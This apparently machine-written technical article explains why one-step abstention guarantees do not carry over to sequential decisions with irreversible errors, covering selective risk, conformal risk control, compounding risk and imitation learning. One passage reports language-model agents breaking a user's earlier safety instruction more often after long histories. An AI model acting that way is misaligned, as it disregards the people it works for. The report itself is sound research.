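# Transferring one-step abstention guarantees to sequential decisions with irreversible errors

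## What does a one-step abstention guarantee promise?

Abstention, in machine learning, is a system's option to decline to predict or act on an input. A classifier of medical scans may pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a driving system may return control to the driver. The idea goes back at least to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition and is also called classification with a reject option. A system that answers only some inputs can err less often on those it does answer. A one-step abstention guarantee, which exists for many such systems, is a proved bound on how often the system errs on single inputs when it does not abstain.

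Many systems act repeatedly, each action changes the situation for the next, and some errors cannot be repaired. A bound on single predictions does not by itself limit the chance of disaster over a sequence of such actions. To extend the guarantee to sequences, researchers have to add something, such as stronger assumptions, more data or a supervisor the system can consult.

### Coverage and selective risk

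The standard definitions come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f predicts a label, and g(x) equals 1 where the system accepts the input x and 0 where it abstains. Inputs X and their true labels Y come from some distribution P, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

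coverage: Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

Coverage, Φ, is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Without the division by Φ, the formula for selective risk gives the joint error rate, which is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. A system that accepts 1% of its inputs and gets 10% of those wrong has a selective risk of 10% but a joint error rate of 0.1%. Some theorems bound selective risk, and others bound the joint error rate.

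In practice, g usually accepts an input if the system's confidence in its prediction reaches a threshold. The table lists ten invented predictions from most to least confident. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
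| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

With no abstention, three predictions in ten are wrong. A threshold of 0.70 cuts the error rate to 14% and lowers coverage to 70%. A threshold of 0.90 removes every error but lowers coverage to 40%. However, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 increases the error rate, because it discards two correct predictions and keeps a wrong one made with 0.88 confidence.

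A better ranking would have avoided this. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with a perfect ordering, which ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. With that ordering, a classifier with overall accuracy a would make no errors at any coverage up to a, and would have accuracy a/c at a higher coverage c. For the ten predictions, that means no errors up to 70% coverage, compared with 40% under the actual ranking. Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to ambiguous labels, weak models, poor ranking, small samples and changes in the data. They also find that the usual recalibration of confidence scores helps little, because it rescales the scores but rarely reorders them.

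Selective risk does not count abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) instead assigns a fixed, known penalty each time the learner abstains, typically smaller than the penalty for an error. Its examples include a doctor who orders more tests before making a diagnosis.

### What each guarantee assumes about the next input

The figures in the table describe answers that have already been checked. A guarantee has to cover new inputs, so it needs an assumption about how these relate to the checked ones. The three main kinds of guarantee differ mainly in this assumption.

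Selective classification in its classical form assumes that the next input is one more independent draw from the distribution P that supplied the earlier data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built a procedure on this assumption for networks that somebody has already trained. The user supplies m labelled examples, a target risk r\* and a small failure probability δ. The procedure tries a series of confidence thresholds by binary search. For each threshold it counts the errors among the accepted examples and computes, from the binomial distribution, how high the true error rate could be before so few errors became implausible. It divides δ among the thresholds it tries, so that the result holds for all of them at once:

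Pr(R(f, g) > r\*) < δ

The probability here is over the random draw of labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a network that was right 93.5% of the time and set a target of 1% error with 99.9% confidence. The resulting classifier accepted 78.6% of a separate test set and erred on 0.92% of what it accepted. Stricter targets need much more data. Certifying an error rate of one in a thousand at the same confidence takes about 6,900 accepted examples with no mistakes, even for a single threshold fixed in advance.

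A stronger promise is possible if the data contain no noise and the true rule lies in the class of hypotheses the learner considers, an assumption called realizability. The hypotheses that fit all the data so far form the version space, which always includes the true rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy abstains wherever any two hypotheses in the version space disagree. Where they all agree, their shared answer must be correct, so the system never errs. This holds wherever the input comes from; only the coverage depends on P. For a finite class, coverage approaches 100% at a rate of 1/m, but for an infinite class it can be very poor. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener exhibit a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero error must reject everything.

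The assumption of independent draws from one distribution fails easily. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 had never met COVID-19. And if a classifier errs on one input in a thousand, an adversary who finds that input can simply repeat it, at which point the classifier errs every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, devised PQ learning for such cases. The learner receives labelled inputs from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q, which may differ from P in any way at all. The correct labelling rule has to be the same under both, and in the main version realizability has to hold. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

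(rejection rate on P) + (joint error rate on Q) ≤ ε

Their algorithm, Rejectron, abstains where consistent hypotheses disagree, but it is more sparing than the zero-error strategy. It runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h that fits the labelled data.
2. Search the class for a rival c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs still accepted.
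3. If there is such a rival, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2. If there is none, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs. This is because the true rule agrees with h on the training data, which makes it a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε, the search would have found a rival and the algorithm would have continued.

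With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the joint error rate on Q is at most 2ε\* and the rejection rate on P at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its complexity by the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. The square root makes small error rates expensive. For d = 10, the formula requires roughly 7.5 billion inputs of each kind to bring the joint error rate down to one in a thousand. That is a worst-case figure, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than constants and logarithms.

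The PQ guarantee bounds the joint error rate, so the selective risk on Q can be much higher if the system accepts little of Q. It limits rejections only on P. The rejection rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 1 when they do not overlap. In that case, the system can abstain on every input from Q and still satisfy the definition.

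Conformal risk control, the remaining kind, makes no use of a hypothesis class. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume only that the m labelled calibration examples and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The user picks a loss of at most B and a parameter λ such that a larger λ never increases the loss on any example. With R̂(λ) for the average loss on the calibration data, the method takes the smallest λ for which

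(m / (m + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (m + 1) ≤ α

The added term treats the unseen example as if it had the worst possible loss. Under some technical conditions, the expected loss on the next example is then at most α.

Suppose the ten predictions in the table are the calibration data, λ is the confidence threshold, and the loss is 1 whenever the system accepts a wrong prediction. At α = 0.2, the rule allows one accepted error but not two, because (1 + 1)/11 is about 0.18 and (2 + 1)/11 is about 0.27. The system therefore accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.66. At α = 0.001, the rule would need at least 999 calibration examples, and with exactly 999 it would allow no accepted errors. This is far fewer than the 6,900 above because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can yield a threshold whose true risk exceeds α.

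What this example controls is the joint error rate. Selective risk does not fit the theorem, because it can rise as the threshold rises, as it did in the table between 0.70 and 0.85. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that for losses which move both ways their method can miss its target by almost any margin. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, supplied a version that does cover selective classification. It picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration data meet the target, and the accuracy among accepted predictions is then at least

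1 − α − 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (m + 1)

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold shifts when one removes a single example. If the ranking is reasonable, K should be small and the correction slight.

### From one input to a trajectory

A one-step guarantee can cover actions as well as predictions. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that decides whether to treat a patient and defers where near-optimal treatment rules disagree. If each deferral earns a small bonus over the value of a random choice, the learner's shortfall against the best rule in its class shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m for m past patients. The learner's decisions have real consequences, but the guarantee is still one-step because each patient is an independent draw and treating one has no effect on who comes next.

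The usual model for actions that affect what comes next is the Markov decision process. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses a finite version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon of T steps, a cost for each action in each state, and transition probabilities. A state describes the situation at one step in enough detail that the probabilities for the next state depend only on it and on the action. A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. A deployment starts in some state s₁, the policy selects a₁, s₂ is drawn from the transition probabilities, and so on up to step T. The resulting sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, … is a trajectory. Its states are the inputs the system receives, and they depend on the system's earlier actions.

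Some actions in a trajectory cannot be made good. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the case of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A catastrophe in this sense is an error whose harm no later action can repair. Its scale is irrelevant: Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count a serious medical error as well as an attack on critical infrastructure. Trajectory risk is the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs between the start of a deployment and its end. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, then

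trajectory risk = 1 − μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

The steps need not be independent for this to hold, because each μₜ is already conditional on what came earlier.

For example, a delivery robot's controller might make 1,000 decisions per deployment, acting on 900 and abstaining on 100, so T = 1,000 and coverage is 90%. A one-step guarantee bounds its selective risk at 0.001, meaning that it errs on at most 1 in 1,000 of the decisions it acts on. The robot's owner, however, wants to know how likely the robot is to get through a deployment without doing irreparable damage.

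| | One-step promise | Trajectory requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | Pr(error on the next input, given no abstention) ≤ ε | Pr(at least one catastrophe in steps 1 to T) ≤ η |
| Where inputs come from | A source that the system's actions do not affect | The starting state, the system's own actions and the transition probabilities |
| What counts | Every error, equally | Errors beyond repair |
| Abstentions | Outside the count | Steps with consequences of their own |

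A one-step abstention guarantee does not ensure safety over a sequence of decisions, for four reasons. First, small risks add up. A guarantee that limits the chance of error to one in a thousand per action still allows an average of 0.9 errors over a deployment of 900 actions. Second, actions change the inputs, so an error rate measured on the states that one policy visits need not hold on the states that another visits. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shift to the agent's own choice of policy. Third, an error can be irreversible, and good performance on the remaining steps does not offset it. Fourth, abstaining can itself do harm, as when a robot stops partway across a road and remains in the way of traffic.

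## How fast do small per-step risks add up?

The delivery robot acts on 900 decisions per deployment. Suppose that it errs on exactly 1 in 1,000 of them, that every error is a catastrophe and that its abstentions do no harm. By the chain rule of probability, its trajectory risk is then 1 − μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T, where μ_t is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it survived all earlier steps.

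The chance of a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, is λₜ = 1 − μₜ. If the robot's errors are independent, λₜ is 0.001 at each of the 900 actions and 0 at the 100 abstentions. The trajectory risk is then 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%.

If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the risk of at least one error at first grows almost in proportion to the number of decisions. It is 1% after 10 decisions and 9.5% after 100, and it passes 50% at the 693rd. A less reliable system reaches 50% much sooner. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% reliability per step, the chance of a run without errors drops below 50% at 69 steps.

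Abstaining more often is of limited help. If the robot acted on only 450 decisions at the same selective risk, its trajectory risk would still be 36%. Lowering that to 1% would limit the robot to 10 decisions. To act on all 900 with a trajectory risk of 1%, it would need an error rate of about 1.1 in 100,000 per decision, one-ninetieth of its current rate.

Over an unlimited run, any constant per-step risk makes catastrophe certain. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version of this without assuming independence. If the conditional risk is at least ε after every safe history, the risk over n steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Long-run survival is possible only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A risk of 0.001/t² at step t adds up to less than 0.2% over all time, whereas 0.001/t eventually leads to catastrophe. This is one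 reason Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret, meaning total regret that goes to zero as T grows, and not just a vanishing average.

Risk per step can also rise as the history grows longer. Shen and colleagues tested whether language-model agents still obey a safety instruction that the user gave earlier and did not repeat. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task but violated the instruction in 1.0% of cases after a short history and 12.4% after a long one.

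### Marginal and conditional risk

The product formula needs conditional risks. A one-step guarantee supplies at best a marginal risk pₜ, which is the chance of an error at step t averaged over all the histories that might have led there. When the steps are independent the two are equal. Otherwise they can differ widely, and the bound that remains is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

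trajectory risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

The robot's per-step risks sum to 0.9, well above the 59% risk if errors were independent. The sum is the expected number of errors, as *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out. If the robot could continue after an error, 37% of its deployments would contain exactly one error and 23% would contain two or more, and the sum counts every error. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid this double counting by adding up the probabilities that each step is the first to violate a constraint. Only one step can be the first, so this sum equals the trajectory risk exactly, but computing it requires a model of how the system moves from state to state.

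The same marginal risk of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with very different totals:

| Relation between the 900 errors | λ at the first action | λ at the 900th action | Trajectory risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All happen together or none does | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Independent | 0.001 | 0.001 | 59% |
| Never more than one per deployment | 0.001 | 0.0099 | 90% |

In the top row, a single hidden fault determines the outcome of every decision, so a robot that gets its first decision right will get them all right. In the bottom row, nine in ten deployments contain one error at a random point. The longer such a robot goes without an error, the more likely its next decision is to be wrong.

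Trajectory risk lies between the largest single-step risk and the sum of all of them. It cannot be lower than the largest, because a catastrophe at the riskiest step is a catastrophe for the whole trajectory. It is close to the largest when errors coincide or when one step is far riskier than all the others combined. It equals the sum when no two errors can occur in the same trajectory, and is close to the sum when errors are independent and the sum is small. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, prove both limits for the product formula and show that the first correction to the sum consists of products of pairs of risks, which are very small when the risks are small. At 1.1 in 100,000 per decision, the robot's union bound and product formula both give a trajectory risk of about 1%.

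Engineers often use the union bound to split a total risk allowance among the steps. The allowance has to cover the whole trajectory. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) describes a robot that replans repeatedly and is always committed to a path with a collision risk below ε. Its lifetime collision risk can still exceed ε because each new plan starts with a fresh allowance.

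### The cost of showing that an error rate is small

The simplest way to show that an error rate is below p is to run n independent trials and see no errors. If the true rate were p or more, the chance of such a clean record would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this has to fall to 5%, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

trials. At the robot's target of 1.1 in 100,000 that is about 270,000 error-free trials, or as many actions as it takes in 300 deployments. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 425,000.

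Running that many trials may be practical for a small robot, particularly if a faithful simulator exists. But the number grows as the 1% has to cover more. To keep the risk at 1% across 1,000 deployments, the owner would need some 270 million trials. Self-driving cars present a similar problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites the report's estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

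Some requirements are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would run for 114 years before one of them failed.

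Extrapolation takes fewer resources. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will respond harmfully to each test query, even if it has not yet done so. They convert these probabilities into scores, fit a curve to the ten highest, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems before release, but they do not prove a bound on the risk. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that they can go wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

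### What an average can hide

Selective risk is an average over accepted inputs, so it can be low overall but very high on a few of them. Suppose the robot errs only at glass doors, which make up 1 in 500 of the decisions it acts on, and it misjudges half of them. Its selective risk is still 1 in 1,000. But if the doors are scattered at random, more than 80% of deployments include at least one, and the robot has only a 50% chance of surviving each door it meets.

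Now suppose the doors are concentrated at one site in 50, where they account for a tenth of the decisions the robot acts on. The average selective risk is unchanged. The robot is perfectly safe at 49 sites and almost certain to cause a catastrophe at the fiftieth, so its trajectory risk averaged over all sites is 2%. An owner with many sites might accept that average, but it greatly understates the risk to people at the fiftieth.

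A bound on expected loss limits only the average, so individual cases can exceed it. This is still true when the loss is measured over an entire run, as in Opoku and Banahene's guarantee, because the average is then taken over runs. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* gives a simple example in which a robot tosses a fair coin and takes a path with a collision risk of 1.5ε on heads and 0.5ε on tails. The robot's average risk meets a limit of ε, but half the time it takes a path known to exceed that limit.

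Concentrated errors also undermine testing. A tester who spreads 270,000 trials over ten randomly chosen sites has an 82% chance of missing the one with the glass doors and recording no errors. That record would seem to establish an error rate of 1.1 in 100,000, when the true average is ninety times higher, because the calculation wrongly treats trials at the same site as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to expect such dependence in real systems. Inputs often change gradually, so a system that enters a region where it fails tends to stay there for a while, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. They find that assuming independence sometimes does no harm but can make reliability claims much too optimistic.

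### Do correlation and recovery make the estimate too pessimistic?

Real errors are seldom independent and many can be corrected, and either fact could make 59% an overestimate. Correlation matters a great deal in an example from Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*. They simulated a robot following a planned path past obstacles while random disturbances pushed it off course, and compared the true collision risk with estimates built from the risks at about 100 points along the path.

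| Method | Estimated collision risk |
|---|---|
| Simulation of whole paths | 1.0% |
| Sum of the risks at each point | 22.7% |
| Product formula with marginal risks, as if independent | 20.4% |
| Product formula with approximate conditional risks | 2.0% |

A robot that drifts into an obstacle is usually in collision at several neighbouring points, so the risks at those points largely overlap. Checking more points along the same path makes the sum of their risks grow without limit, and the collision probability calculated by treating them as independent approaches 100%, although the path is no more dangerous.

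Correlation helps when it is between errors at different steps of the same trajectory, because it then concentrates a given average number of errors in fewer trajectories and leaves more trajectories error-free. Janson and colleagues could use this because they had a model of the robot's motion and could simulate entire paths. Without such a model, the sum is the only one of the three estimates certain to err on the safe side when it combines the risks. But *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes that overestimated risk can leave a planner with no acceptable path, so that the robot freezes.

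The correlation also has to be very strong to make much difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often language models lose track of a problem's state during long chains of reasoning. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. If each step depends only on the one before, these figures imply an average error rate of about 3.3%. Treating the steps as independent at that rate gives a 3.5% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error. Accounting for the correlation raises that chance only to 4.3%, and the higher error rate after an error is irrelevant if the first error is catastrophic.

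Safeguards reduce risk less when their errors are correlated with the system's. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much redundancy can help when errors are independent. The method splits a task into single steps, samseveral answers for each step, and proceeds only when one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each sample is right 99% of the time and all wrong samples give the same answer, a four-vote lead cuts the error rate to about 1 in 100 million per step, or about a 1% chance of any error over a million steps. The total number of samples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. But if the samples share a mistake, extra samples will only add votes for the wrong answer.

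Butler and Finelli examined the same problem in software that runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote. If each program fails once in a million executions, runs once per second, and fails independently of the others, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Experiments cannot narrow this range, because showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

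Recovery can reduce the risk more dependably, since only irreparable errors count towards trajectory risk. If one in a hundred of the robot's errors were irreparable, its trajectory risk would be 0.9%. However, a one-step guarantee counts all errors equally, so it doesn't limit the share that are irreparable. In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, about 90% of runs fail irreversibly within 100 steps. If the system has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 40% do.

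## What happens when the system's own actions choose its next inputs?

A robot's actions determine where it is next, and its error rate depends on where it is. The estimates so far were mostly based on a given error rate, regardless of where the robot's earlier actions had led it.

The problem is easiest to see in imitation learning, where a learner trains on recordings of an expert performing a task. The most common method, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. The inputs are the states that the expert visited, and the labels are the actions that the expert took there. Suppose the delivery robot learns in this way from a skilled operator who always kept it in the middle of the pavement. Things can then go wrong as follows:

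1. Tests on further recordings of the operator establish that the robot's error rate is at most ε on the states that the operator visits.
2. In deployment the robot starts in such a state and drives well until it makes one wrong turn, which leaves a wheel hanging over the kerb.
3. No recording contains this state. The error rate is an average over the operator's states, and the kerb has no weight in that average.
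4. The robot's next action may therefore be wrong with any probability up to 100%, and it may lead to a state even further from the recordings.

The system's own actions change the distribution of its inputs. This is policy-induced distribution shift, which imitation learning researchers usually call covariate shift.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner imitating an expert for T steps has an expected total loss at most T²ε higher than the expert's. Here, each step's loss is between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits in those T steps.

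The proof looks at the first error. Write εₜ for the learner's error rate on the expert's states at step t. Until its first error the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, and the probability that the first error comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that there is no guarantee of any kind, and the learner may pay the full cost of 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left. Hence

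extra cost ≤ ε₁ · T + ε₂ · (T − 1) + … + ε_T · 1 ≤ T · (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit on expected loss is 10 units. If each error lost one unit and had no effect on later steps, the expected loss would be 0.1. The actual value depends on when the errors occur. A learner that errs 10% of the time at the first step and never afterwards has an average error rate of 0.001, and its expected loss can reach the full 10 units. If the error rate is 0.001 at every step, the expected loss is at most about 4.9. For the robot's 1,000 steps, the limit is 1,000 units, which is already the most a deployment can lose.

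The same growth appears outside robotics. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Its input is the correct previous item during training but its own previous output in use. By Kääriäinen's formula, an error rate of 0.1 per 100 items in training rises to an average of 4.7 per 100 in use.

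The square applies to the total cost, not to the probability of an error. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the system can err, and the other from the number of steps that an error can spoil. By the union bound, the probability of ever departing from the expert's behaviour is at most Tε, or 10% in the example. If the expert never causes a catastrophe, the same bound applies to trajectory risk. Even if most errors are reparable, distribution shift makes it much harder to argue that the real risk is lower than this. An error that does no damage in itself can put the robot in a state where its next error is fatal, so harmless errors have to be counted too.

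### Can more data or a live expert remove the square?

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, no learner can use its data well enough to stop loss from growing with the square of the task length T. Ross and Bagnell's bound left this open because it starts from a given error rate. With m demonstrated trajectories and |S| possible states, every learner faces some task on which its expected loss is at least of the order of |S|T²/m, up to the maximum loss of T. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. Keeping the loss at a given level therefore takes four times as many demonstrations when the task is twice as long.

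Their worst-case task has one absorbing state, which the learner can never leave and where it earns no reward. In every other state, the expert's action sends the learner to a fresh random state, and any other action sends it to the absorbing one. Many states are rare enough that the demonstrations probably miss some of them, and in those states the learner has to guess the expert's action.

Rajaraman and colleagues also let the learner practise for m episodes and ask the expert about any state it reaches, but the bound did not improve. A learner that ignores the expert's advice falls into the absorbing state and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns most by following the advice at every step, which produces the same data as watching demonstrations. But if the learner knows the transition probabilities, for instance from an accurate simulator, it can work out how to correct a mistake,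 and its loss grows at most in proportion to T^1.5 for a given number of demonstrations.

### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

Live advice is worth more when mistakes can be undone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy, if desired with the expert taking some of the actions, and record the states it visits.
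3. Have the expert label each of these states with the right action, and add them to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare the learner with hybrids that follow it for the first t steps and the expert from then on. Consecutive hybrids differ in who chooses one action. If the learner and the expert would choose differently at that step, the change adds at most u to the total cost; otherwise it adds nothing. Over T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states. For DAgger, ε is roughly the error rate of the best available policy on the states collected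 over all rounds, and the bound includes a further constant.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares tasks that differ only in how fast the expert can recover. Ignoring constants, its worst-case results for T = 100 and ε = 0.001 are:

| Time the expert needs to recover from one wrong action | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 steps | 10 | 0.5 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

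The bottom row covers catastrophes, where one action can spoil all the remaining steps. In that case u is about as large as T, so uTε is about T²ε again. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu et al., 2023) points out that risk-sensitive environments often lack the recoverability that DAgger needs. Training is also hazardous, because the learner has to make mistakes in the real environment before the expert can correct them.

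### How log loss can remove the dependence on the horizon

In 2024, Foster and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for behaviour cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes it as showing that changing the loss alone can remove any adverse dependence on the horizon. The new loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave the expert's action. Summed over a trajectory, it measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the learner's policy, so a learner that minimises it is fitting entire trajectories.

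The reason this helps is easiest to see with a deterministic expert and a finite class of policies Π that includes the expert's own. Take a policy that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction ρ of trajectories. The chance that it nevertheless matches the expert throughout m independent demonstrations is (1 − ρ)ᵐ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the demonstrations therefore satisfies

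ρ ≤ ln(|Π| / δ) / m

and its extra cost is at most ρT. For a million policies and 95% confidence, about 1,700 demonstrations bring ρ down to 1%. This holds whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. The extra cost is then at most 1% of the largest possible total, and if the expert never causes a catastrophe, the trajectory risk is also at most 1%.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who keep the error rate per step fixed as T grows. Here the number of full demonstrations is fixed, and a longer demonstration contains more labelled steps. The result is also consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues, who allow a separate choice of action for every state at every step. In their setting ln|Π| grows in proportion to |S|T, so the extra cost ρT again grows with T². One of their methods minimises log loss and still has a quadratic rate. The improvement therefore needs a class of policies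 whose size does not grow with the horizon, such as one neural network that chooses the action at every step.

| Setting | Extra cost, up to constants and logarithms | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with a known error rate | T²ε | ε refers to the expert's states |
| Any learner, in the worst case | at least \|S\|T²/m | Unknown dynamics, a separate choice at each state and step, and mistakes that may be permanent |
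| DAgger | uTε | ε refers to the learner's states, and the expert can recover at a cost of at most u |
| Behaviour cloning with log loss | T · ln\|Π\| / m | The class contains the expert's policy and does not grow with T |

### Where the favourable assumptions fail

Research since 2025 has mostly tested these assumptions. One is realizability, here meaning that the learner can copy the expert exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained learners that saw only part of the state to imitate an expert that had more information. Behaviour cloning's error rose steeply with the horizon, and DAgger's rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks where exact copying was possible. The comparison suggests that errors may compound mainly because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, a problem that more demonstrations would not fix.

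The argument from ρ also assumes that actions come from a finite list. A robot that sets a steering angle will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, so it departs from the expert in nearly every trajectory and the argument fails. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in apparently benign systems where both the expert and the learned policy are simple. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid this. In a system that magnifies each deviation by 5% per step, an error of one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps.

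More complex policies can reduce the problem in some systems. Rounding the actions to a finite list is another option, but it adds its own error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that, even in a well-behaved system, learners that use recordings alone cannot in general do better than T times the sum of the sampling error and the rounding error. Extra data reduce only the sampling error.

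*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* recommends having the robot carry out several predicted actions before it looks again, which leaves fewer decisions at which errors can compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, dispute that this is the main reason the practice works. Human demonstrators remember what they did earlier, but most robot policies receive only the last frame or two. In the paper's experiments, this mismatch affected how long a robot should act before looking again much more than compounding errors did. Policies with a long enough memory did best when they looked again after every action. Poor performance on long tasks is therefore not always a sign of distribution shift.

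Language-model agents face a version of the shift in which their own earlier output is part of the next input. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that software-engineering agents drifted further from the expert's states as a task went on. To correct this, they let the student model start a task, switch to an expert model at a random turn, and train the student on the expert's part. In one case the student searched for a bug in vain for 29 turns before the expert took over and fixed it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the method achieved relative improvements over ordinary imitation of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee because the states after the switch are not ones the student would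 have reached alone.

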